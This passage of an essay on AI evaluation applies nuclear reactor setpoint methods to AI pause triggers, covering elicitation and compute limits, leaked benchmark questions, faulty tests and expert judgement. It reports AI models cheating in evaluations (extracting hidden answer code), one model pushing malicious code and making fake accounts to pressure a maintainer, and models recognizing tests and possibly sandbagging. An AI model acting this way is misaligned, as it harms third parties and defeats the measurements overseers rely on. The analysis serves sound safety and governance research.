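| Weak elicitation | Too low | Late |
| Test questions in the training data | Too high | Early |
| Tests that reject correct answers | Too low | Late |
| Unrepresentative tasks | Either | Either |
| Undetected cheating | Too high | Early |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | Late |

NuScale did not let opposing biases cancel, and the same caution makes sense for the high and low errors in measuring AI capability. The next model might have clean training data and weak elicitation, in which case no inflation from contamination would offset the underestimate.

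### Compute limits and later gains

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is only about one test configuration.

One part of the configuration is easy to vary. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (pieces of words) a model may process before they stop it. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised those limits for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They also let the models summarize earlier work when they ran out of room, and submit answers repeatedly. The last column below divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the budget increase:

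| Benchmark | Usual budget | Raised budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's small gain is misleading because its budget rose by only about a third. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit. All ten models tested on a separate set of 71 hacking exercises were also still improving, even at 50 million tokens.

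Some of the improvement came from repeated attempts. A run counted as a success if any submission was correct, and in half the runs the model was told after each submission whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points with that feedback and 9 without it. For a trigger, the first figure matters for work like programming, where running the code shows whether it works, and the second for work like choosing an experiment, which has no such check.

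Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget may understate each generation by more than the last. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget also changes how fast the frontier appears to move. If a test understated every model by the same factor, the error would cancel out in a trigger based on the pace of progress, but a growing error would make progress look slower than it is. For example, if a test understates one model's time horizon by a factor of 1.5 and its successor's by a factor of 2, an eightfold increase in the measured horizon means the true horizon grew by a factor of 8 × 2 / 1.5 ≈ 10.7.

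Capability can also rise after the test. According to *The Elicitation Game*, people have sometimes drawn out a model's latent abilities long after its release. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe separate gains from more computing at the time of use, better surrounding software and access to restricted assets, none of which requires a better base model. A trigger based on a single test of each model at the end of training would miss all these gains.

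METR (2024) suggested adding a safety margin for capability gains from better tools, and ran preliminary experiments on agents built from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to estimate the size of those gains. The gains resemble instrument drift, except that drift can go in either direction and better tools nearly always make a model more capable. Evaluators have not agreed on how large the margin should be.

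### Whether evaluators can bound the gap

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that a developer can deal with this by eliciting a model's capabilities at least as well as its users could, forecasting how much the users' methods will improve, and retesting as they do. The article concedes that a developer probably cannot match what the whole machine learning research community might do with a model whose weights are public.

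That concession matters less for a trigger on a company's own research, because the people who might get more out of the model are the company's staff, and it knows their tools and budgets. If its best engineers have tried hard to make the model do research and extra effort no longer helps, the gap between the measured capability and what the model can do is probably small, at least until they invent a better method or someone steals the model.

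The best evidence for this view is that some scores level off. On HealthBench, a 625-fold increase in the budget added only 0.3 points, and all six models had levelled off within the usual budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large budget added at most 0.3 points. An evaluator with results like these could reasonably include a small allowance for compute in the calculation.

Still, McFadyen and colleagues caution that a flat curve describes their method and does not rule out larger gains from different tools. Curves can also start rising again with a new generation of models. In hacking tests, a larger token budget had rarely helped until November 2025, but UK AISI and the company Irregular found that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times more tokens. An allowance based on the earlier models would have been too small within months.

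A similar surprise occurred in research engineering, which is closer to what a trigger would measure. joelbkr recalls in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that the team behind one set of tasks expected scores to level off as models made more attempts, but the scores kept rising.

So evaluators can bound the gap for a particular model and set of tools. Like an instrument calibration, that bound is valid for a limited time, and nobody has yet shown how long that should be.

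### Leaked questions and faulty tests

If a model has seen the test questions during training, its score partly reflects memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for this in four base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out its complete question and reference answer, neither of which was in the input.

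ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96 percent of the HumanEval programming test this way. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell by 16.6 points, moving it from first place among the four models to last. The other three lost 1.3, 1.5 and 5.0 points.

The true error could be smaller or larger than these losses. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100 to 3.7 percent, but the model could probably have solved many of those problems without having seen them. On the other hand, the strict matching rule misses anything a model remembers but does not write out word for word.

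Another way to check for memorization is to change the questions. The same study tested models on 89 software tasks and on versions with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. Some of the drop could be because the altered tasks are harder. But memorization probably explains part of Kimi's drop. On 9 of 63 tasks in another benchmark, Kimi's output included grading rules that were missing from its instructions, compared with one task for its predecessor.

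Leaks and faulty scoring can affect the same benchmark. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software tasks, and OpenAI audited some that models often failed. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that 138 tasks were audited, and *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that reject correct work. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. An honest and competent model should therefore lose some points on correct solutions.

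Yet by September 2026 the top score was 97 percent, which leaves only 15 failures, so the leading model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty tasks. A correct solution can pass a faulty test by luck, for example by using the exact function name the test expects, but 67 such cases look more like memorization. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February, after finding that every leading model it tested could reproduce the official solution or exact wording of some tasks.

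Leaked test questions mostly risk an early halt if the trigger is a fixed threshold, but they can delay a halt if the trigger is based on the rate of improvement. If one model scores 97 percent from memory, its successor can improve by at most three points.

### Tasks that stand in for research

A test score is a surrogate for the ability to do research, much as ΔT is a surrogate for reactor power. Engineers can rely on ΔT because they know how it relates to power and when that relationship fails. The relationship between test scores and research ability is known only through rough comparisons, such as Naam's factor of 33 between METR's tasks and OpenAI's internal work.

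The factor will probably change over time. If it stayed the same, designers could divide by it, even if it were as large as 33. Developers train models on tasks that resemble popular benchmarks, which can raise the scores faster than it improves the research. The factor then grows, and the trigger acts earlier than intended. If models instead improve most at something the benchmark leaves out, such as choosing which experiments to run, the trigger acts late. Evaluators have not agreed on the size or sign of this error.

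### Cheating

In a capability test, cheating means getting the result by a route that the rules forbid or that exploits a fault in the test. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depended mainly on how METR scored such attempts:

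| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing, because METR discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

A trigger set at the 59-hour analytical limit from the earlier example would not have tripped under METR's usual rule, but would have under the other two. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 24, or about 18 months of progress at a doubling time of four months.

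Counting cheating as failure can make the reading too low, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids guessing whether it could have, but it left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust, and it relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

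UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model it checked attempted to cheat in hacking tests. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. AISI used an AI monitor to find the attempts and treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some. Asking the models was unreliable because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

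AISI's staff also review transcripts by hand, and to their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated their published results. But reviewers can miss cheating they don't recognize, so the cases they detect give only a lower bound on the error, and a setpoint calculation needs an upper bound.

### Models that recognize a test

During a UK AISI hacking test with internet access in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs.

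*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how common this was by running eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. The later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

AISI could not tell how much of this apparently large improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. The newer Claude models raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether they behave as intended) much more often in their written reasoning. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs, but it identified such a test 45 percent of the time when the researchers asked about the purpose afterwards. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic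 and AISI disagree about the explanation for the improvement.

Recognizing a test could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It might attack less often if it believed the targets were real. Whether a test overstates or understates a model's willingness to attack therefore depends on how that model behaves when it suspects the situation is fake.

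Models seem to be getting better at recognizing tests. In April 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) reported that an earlier set of models could not reliably distinguish the institute's scenarios from real use. Later that month, UK AISI found that every model in a newer set could do so when prompted. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) offers a way to measure how recognizable a given test is, but it does not show how much recognition changes the result.

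These experiments measure what models choose to do, while most pause triggers would measure what models can do. A model's choices could still affect a capability measurement, because a model that recognizes the test might hold back. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) warns that evaluators would then underestimate capability, and that methods for detecting such underperformance remain underdeveloped. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team had to work out which of five models were underperforming and on which tests.

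Researchers have had some success recovering hidden abilities, and *The Elicitation Game* found that further training worked better than prompting. But those researchers knew the abilities were there. There is no agreed figure for how much underperformance lowers scores in ordinary tests, or whether it does so at all.

### When the instrument responds to the test

Engineers can include a bias in a setpoint calculation if they know its sign and can bound its size. The bias from testing a model with a small token budget nearly meets those conditions, but the bias from a model recognizing that it is being tested does not. Test recognition also undermines calibration itself, which is useful only if the error found in a test indicates the error in use.

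Pressure transmitters can also behave differently on a test bench than in service. At Wolsong, plant staff suspected that high static pressure during operation caused an error that calibration at low pressure would miss. But engineers can apply the same pressure in a test, and the transmitter will respond the same way whether or not anyone is calibrating it.

Evaluators can imitate real working conditions too, but a model may still find clues that it is being tested. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an AI agent that, despite countermeasures, identified the institute by name from inside a closed test environment and inferred who one of its operators was. A more capable model is likely to find more clues, so the measurement error may depend on the capability being tested.

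A model's answers can also wrongly reassure an evaluator about how it will act. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. It still continued the attack in every sample that included all 16.

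An error that grows with capability can defeat a margin that looked adequate when designers chose it. Suppose a model with a true time horizon of 16 hours scores only 8, so the test understates it by one doubling. Designers who assume that this error is constant would halve the 59-hour limit and set the trigger at 29.5 hours. Now suppose that the error grows by half a doubling each time the true horizon doubles:

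| True horizon | Measured horizon |
|---|---|
| 16 hours | 8 hours |
| 59 hours | 15 hours |
| 128 hours | 23 hours |
| 218 hours | 29.5 hours |

The trigger would act when the true horizon reached 218 hours, nearly four times the limit. If the horizon doubles every four months, the trigger would be about seven and a half months late.

The growth rate in this example is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. If the error grew by a full doubling for every doubling of capability, the measured horizon would stay at 8 hours as the models improved, like a leaking transmitter whose output stops rising at 900 psig.

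## Setting an AI trigger without an agreed error model

If a test understates AI capability by an amount that grows from model to model, designers can't treat the error as an ordinary allowance. The argument against copying the reactor method directly has four steps:

1. A setpoint protects a limit only if the measurement error has a bound.
2. A bound requires either data from a stable population or a good argument that the error can't exceed some value.
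3. Evaluators have not agreed on either for AI capability.
4. Therefore designers of a pause trigger can't simply subtract a margin from the limit.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise is slightly too strong. A trigger set very low might protect the limit even if nobody knew the size of the error, just as mPower's extra 55 psi would cover some errors missing from its calculation. But without a bound on the error, nobody can show in advance that the trigger will act in time. The bound doesn't have to be absolute, since reactor instruments only have to meet the 95/95 criterion. A trigger based on the rate of progress requires less knowledge of the error, because an error that multiplies every model's score equally cancels out. Designers would still have to bound how much the error changes between models.

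The second premise holds up better. Transmitters of one type share a design, so last year's errors help predict next year's, but a new AI model may differ from its predecessors in ways that matter for the test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a similar problem with judging risk. Most mature safety-critical industries apply predefined criteria within a stable baseline, while AI developers increasingly measure added risk against baselines that differ between companies. A bounding argument doesn't need a population. The best one available for AI is that skilled staff can get no more out of a model, but this applies only to one model and one set of tools for a limited time.

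The best evidence for the third premise is a margin that Anthropic tried to use. Its first safety policy mentioned a sixfold scaling buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, because its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough predictions. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) had found its capability levels far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high. More powerful models existed by the time longer studies finished.

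Reactor setpoints also depend on judgement, so it would be too simple to contrast nuclear data with AI guesswork. The mPower channel's largest allowance is a round number, and the 2018 standard accepts bounding estimates where data are scarce. But a reviewer who doubts a judgement about how heat affects a transmitter can test it in an oven, and the result will still apply to that type of transmitter next year. A judgement about hidden AI capability is harder to check and may be out of date by the next release.

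Without an agreed error model, designers can still subtract a margin based on judgement, but they can't claim that it gives a 95 percent chance of acting in time. They can also look for substitutes that depend less on knowing the error.

### Expert judgement

In structured elicitation, analysts ask several experts for a range instead of a single number. For example, each expert might give an upper limit, with 95 percent confidence, on the factor by which the test underestimates. The experts then compare reasons and revise their answers, and the analysts combine the revised answers. Analysts can also ask the experts questions with known answers to check whose 95 percent ranges contain the truth 95 percent of the time.

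*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) outlines such a method for biological weapons. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold might be crossed if the chance of a successful attack doubled in at least a tenth of the simulated cases, mainly because of help at the hardest stages. These estimates don't exist yet, and nobody can check them against attacks that have never happened. Estimates from experts on AI research would be easier to check, because later tests of the same model could prove them wrong within months.

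The trigger depends heavily on how analysts combine the experts' answers. Suppose five experts give upper bounds of 1.5, 2, 2, 3 and 8. Dividing an analytical limit of 59 hours by the median answer gives a trigger of 29.5 hours, while dividing it by the highest gives 7.4 hours. At a doubling time of four months, the lower trigger would be reached eight months earlier. The highest answer may come from an overcautious expert or from the only one who has noticed a real problem.

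Judgement is weaker still without this structure. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so the company based its conclusion about the model's capability mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if all 16 had agreed, the survey would show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than 17 percent of similar staff disagreed. They could still all be wrong, and colleagues who use the same model with the same tools may overlook the same things. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion.

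### Training compute

Regulators have already used compute thresholds. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model presents systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, required reporting at 10²⁶ operations, but neither threshold stops development.

Fixed thresholds like these loosen as training gets more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations will match today's 10²⁶ model after

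ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

Making the threshold ten times stricter therefore gains only about two years. Regulators could cut the threshold by two-thirds each year, but they would need to know how fast efficiency was improving. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that intolerable risks do not necessarily require large training runs, partly because fine-tuning open models is getting cheaper.

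They describe compute as a common first filter for deciding which models need closer examination. It could also limit the jump between tests, for instance through a rule against training a model with more than three times the compute of the largest one that evaluators have fully tested. Such a rule would make it harder to pass the danger point in a single step, though it wouldn't show where that point is.

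### Treating a threshold as crossed unless it can be ruled out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include filters for weapons-related requests and stronger security against theft of the model. The threshold for these protections was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 crossed this threshold but could not rule it out. The model had clearly outperformed its predecessor on some relevant tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before.

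Anthropic said at the time that its policy required the stronger protections unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. If further testing showed that Opus 4 was far enough below, Anthropic could remove them. This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, so poor measurement makes the trigger act earlier, as in a reactor.

The rule still contains a hidden margin, because someone has to decide what "sufficiently far" means. Leaving this to judgment was manageable in 2025 partly because the protections were affordable. A halt would cost far more, so a company would have a strong reason to conclude that its model was far enough below the threshold.

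In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the model's sabotage risks, which is a much easier response to doubt than pausing.

The rule also affects when the threshold counts as crossed. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that the pace of AI progress had not yet doubled, but that it was "less confident" about this than before. A strict version of the 2025 rule would probably have counted the threshold as crossed then, about three months before Anthropic announced that it was. Zinner reports that even in November, the company judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not itself met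 the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

Once models are too capable for the available tests, though, nobody can rule out danger, and every new model sets off the trigger. A trip caused by uncertainty is also less persuasive than one caused by evidence of danger. Anthropic found that its own uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

### Stopping when the measurement fails

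A failed or missing measurement could trigger a pause, just as a reactor shuts down if its rod magnets lose power.

Raman and colleagues propose such a rule. A model that cannot tell a test from real use should guess right about half the time. If a model is right at least 60 percent of the time, they would stop scaling it up unless there was strong evidence that it was aligned, because many of its other test results might no longer be trustworthy. They call the 60 percent threshold preliminary. A model that was only guessing would reach it about one time in five with 25 questions, but about one time in 100 with 150 questions. A model could also defeat the test by deliberately answering at random.

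This rule might already have stopped several companies, given what UK AISI found in April about models recognizing its tests. Without strong evidence of alignment, those models would have had to stay paused until someone restored the measurement, and nobody knows how long that would take.

A rule with a deadline would be more practical. Reactor licences often allow a set time to repair a faulty channel. Similarly, if a capability test can no longer measure a model's abilities, evaluators could have 30 days to produce a harder one, and development would have to stop if they didn't. Developers would then have a strong reason to pay for harder tests early. They might also lobby for tests that are easy to maintain but are poor measures of danger, so someone else should choose the tests.

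### Several unlike measures

Reactors often have backup trips that respond to a different variable from the primary trip. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify its figures.

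Designers would have to decide how many measures must agree before a halt. Suppose there are three independent measures, each with a 30 percent chance of acting too late and a 10 percent chance of a false alarm:

| Rule for a halt | Acts too late | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one measure | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All three | 65.7% | 0.1% |

Each extra condition on a trigger reduces false alarms but makes a late halt more likely. Anthropic's threshold for faster progress combines several conditions, so it is biased towards a late halt.

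The table assumes that the errors are independent, but weak elicitation or test recognition could lower the scores on three benchmarks at once. Compute allocation is a more useful check because a model can't reduce it by underperforming on a test, although it is weaker evidence of what the model can do.

### A record of retests

Reactor engineers estimate drift from the values technicians find at each calibration. Evaluators could collect similar data by testing each model when it is new, then retesting it six and 12 months later with the best methods available at the time. If a model's measured time horizon is 10 hours in the first test and 14 hours in the second, the first test understated it by a factor of at least 1.4.

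Suppose evaluators have collected *n* of these factors, and the next model comes from the same population. Each of the *n* + 1 models is equally likely to have the largest factor, so

chance that the next factor exceeds all earlier ones = 1 / (*n* + 1)

Nineteen models would bring this down to 5 percent, but meeting the 95/95 criterion would still take 59, as in Wilks's method.

If the underestimates grow with each generation, the next model's will often exceed the largest earlier underestimate. Nobody has yet measured such growth, but the retests would reveal it. Evaluators could then increase the allowance for each new generation, much as engineers do for drift that grows with time.

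To build this record, companies would have to keep old models available, and evaluators would need private tasks and complete notes on the tools and token budgets they used. The record would show only the abilities that later methods elicited, so if a model held back in both tests, the first measurement would look accurate when it wasn't. Even so, the record is the most promising substitute because it would gradually replace judgement with data.

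### Published margins and their critics

Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, setting thresholds at a "substantial" increase in risk, before it becomes "severe". For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one of their thresholds is a 25-point increase in an attacker's chance of success. Developers could compare this threshold with either the average result of a trial or the upper end of its confidence interval. If the interval includes the threshold, they should test more people.

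Using the upper end is safer but requires large trials. Suppose half the participants have access to an AI model, and about 50 percent of people in each group succeed. With 25 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.25 / 25) = 0.14, or 14 points

The 95 percent interval is then about ±28 points, so a trial that found no effect still couldn't rule out a 25-point increase. If the trial found a 15-point increase, ruling out 25 would take about 190 people in each group. Models would improve while the larger trial ran, so a developer should apply the stronger protections in the meantime, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. The 25-point figure is also a judgement and isn't derived from an estimate of measurement error.

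For AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold of five times the earlier rate of progress, sustained for at least three months. They chose it because it fits the language of all three leading companies' frameworks. Three months at five times the normal pace brings 12 extra months of progress, the same gain as a year at twice the pace. They call the threshold conservative because it counts only progress made before the newest model could help with research. Companies should therefore find it easy to accept as a minimum, but as protection it errs toward triggering too late. It also has no allowance for measurement error.

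Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, wrote that it remained unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* describes direct limits on risk as more principled than limits on capability, but harder to use. Anthropic now recommends an overall safety argument, which can include evidence that a fixed number would ignore, but concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument.

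The critics are right that no published threshold is derived from a measured error. But a company without a numerical threshold still has to decide when to stop, and outsiders can't easily tell whether its standard has changed. A provisional number is therefore useful now, provided the people who set it say which parts are guesses. Raman and colleagues similarly argue for thresholds that are "good, not perfect".

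### A worked specification

This example uses Anterola and colleagues' measure of progress and adds the allowances that a reactor setpoint would have. The judgements are only illustrative.

| Entry | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Pace of progress on a capability index over three months, including internal models, divided by a fixed earlier pace | Evidence that evaluators can calculate it; judgement that it tracks danger |
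| Safety limit | 5 times the earlier pace | Judgement, based on company frameworks |
| Delay | 4.5 months | Partly evidence, from assessments in 2026 |
| Growth during the delay | The pace doubles every 6 months | Judgement |
| Error from the choice of analysis | Factor of 1.53 | Evidence, from one company |
| Error from weaker elicitation of newer models | Factor of 1.2 | Judgement, until retests replace it |
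| Hidden ability and test recognition | No number; covered by the next rule | Judgement |
| Lost measurement | 30 days to restore it, then a halt | Judgement |
| Retest | Every 6 months; investigate if the recalculated pace is 10% higher, treat the measurement as lost at 20% | Method from reactor practice; numbers from judgement |
| Revision | An outside body | Judgement |

The delay includes three months to assess the result and stop. The other month and a half is there because an average over three months shows roughly how fast progress was in the middle of that period. If the pace doubles every six months, it grows during the delay by a factor of 2^(4.5/6) = 1.68. The analytical limit is therefore

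5 / 1.68 = 2.97 times the earlier pace

The factor of 1.53 is the upper end of METR's range for Anthropic divided by its main estimate, or 2.9 / 1.9. The elicitation error always makes progress look too slow, so it counts in full:

trigger = 2.97 / (1.53 × 1.2) = 1.6 times the earlier pace

METR's estimate of 1.9 and an April figure for Claude Mythos Preview are both already above this trigger. Anterola and colleagues calculated that Anthropic's models gained 16 points on its index in the 134 days before that release. The same gain took 357 days in the baseline period. The ratio is 357 / 134 = 2.66, well below their threshold of 5.

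Whether this trigger would have stopped development depends heavily on how fast the pace itself is growing, which is a guess:

| The pace of progress | Trigger | Tripped by 1.9? | Tripped by 2.66? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 2.7 | No | Narrowly not |
| Doubles every 12 months | 2.1 | No | Yes |
| Doubles every 6 months | 1.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Doubles every 3 months | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, a company would have to stop even if its progress were no faster than before. The better-supported error factor of 1.53 can't determine the trigger on its own, because the guess about growth can change the trigger nearly threefold. One sensible response would be to require stronger safeguards and urgent testing at 1.6, and a halt at 2.7 or whenever the measurement fails. That makes a false alarm less disruptive but increases the risk of stopping too late.

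Because the calculation involves so much judgement, it matters who can change it. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. The change may have been reasonable, but Anthropic both set the standard and had to meet it. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51 and 78 percent of AI experts wanted third parties to set thresholds of this kind. In its policy, Anthropic also favours third-party governance of all the leading developers.

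Under this specification, the outside body could lower the trigger at any time. It could raise the trigger only after publishing new evidence, and never while the latest measurement was within the error allowance of the trigger. For example, if several years of retests showed that the elicitation factor never exceeded 1.05, the trigger could rise from 1.6 to 1.9.
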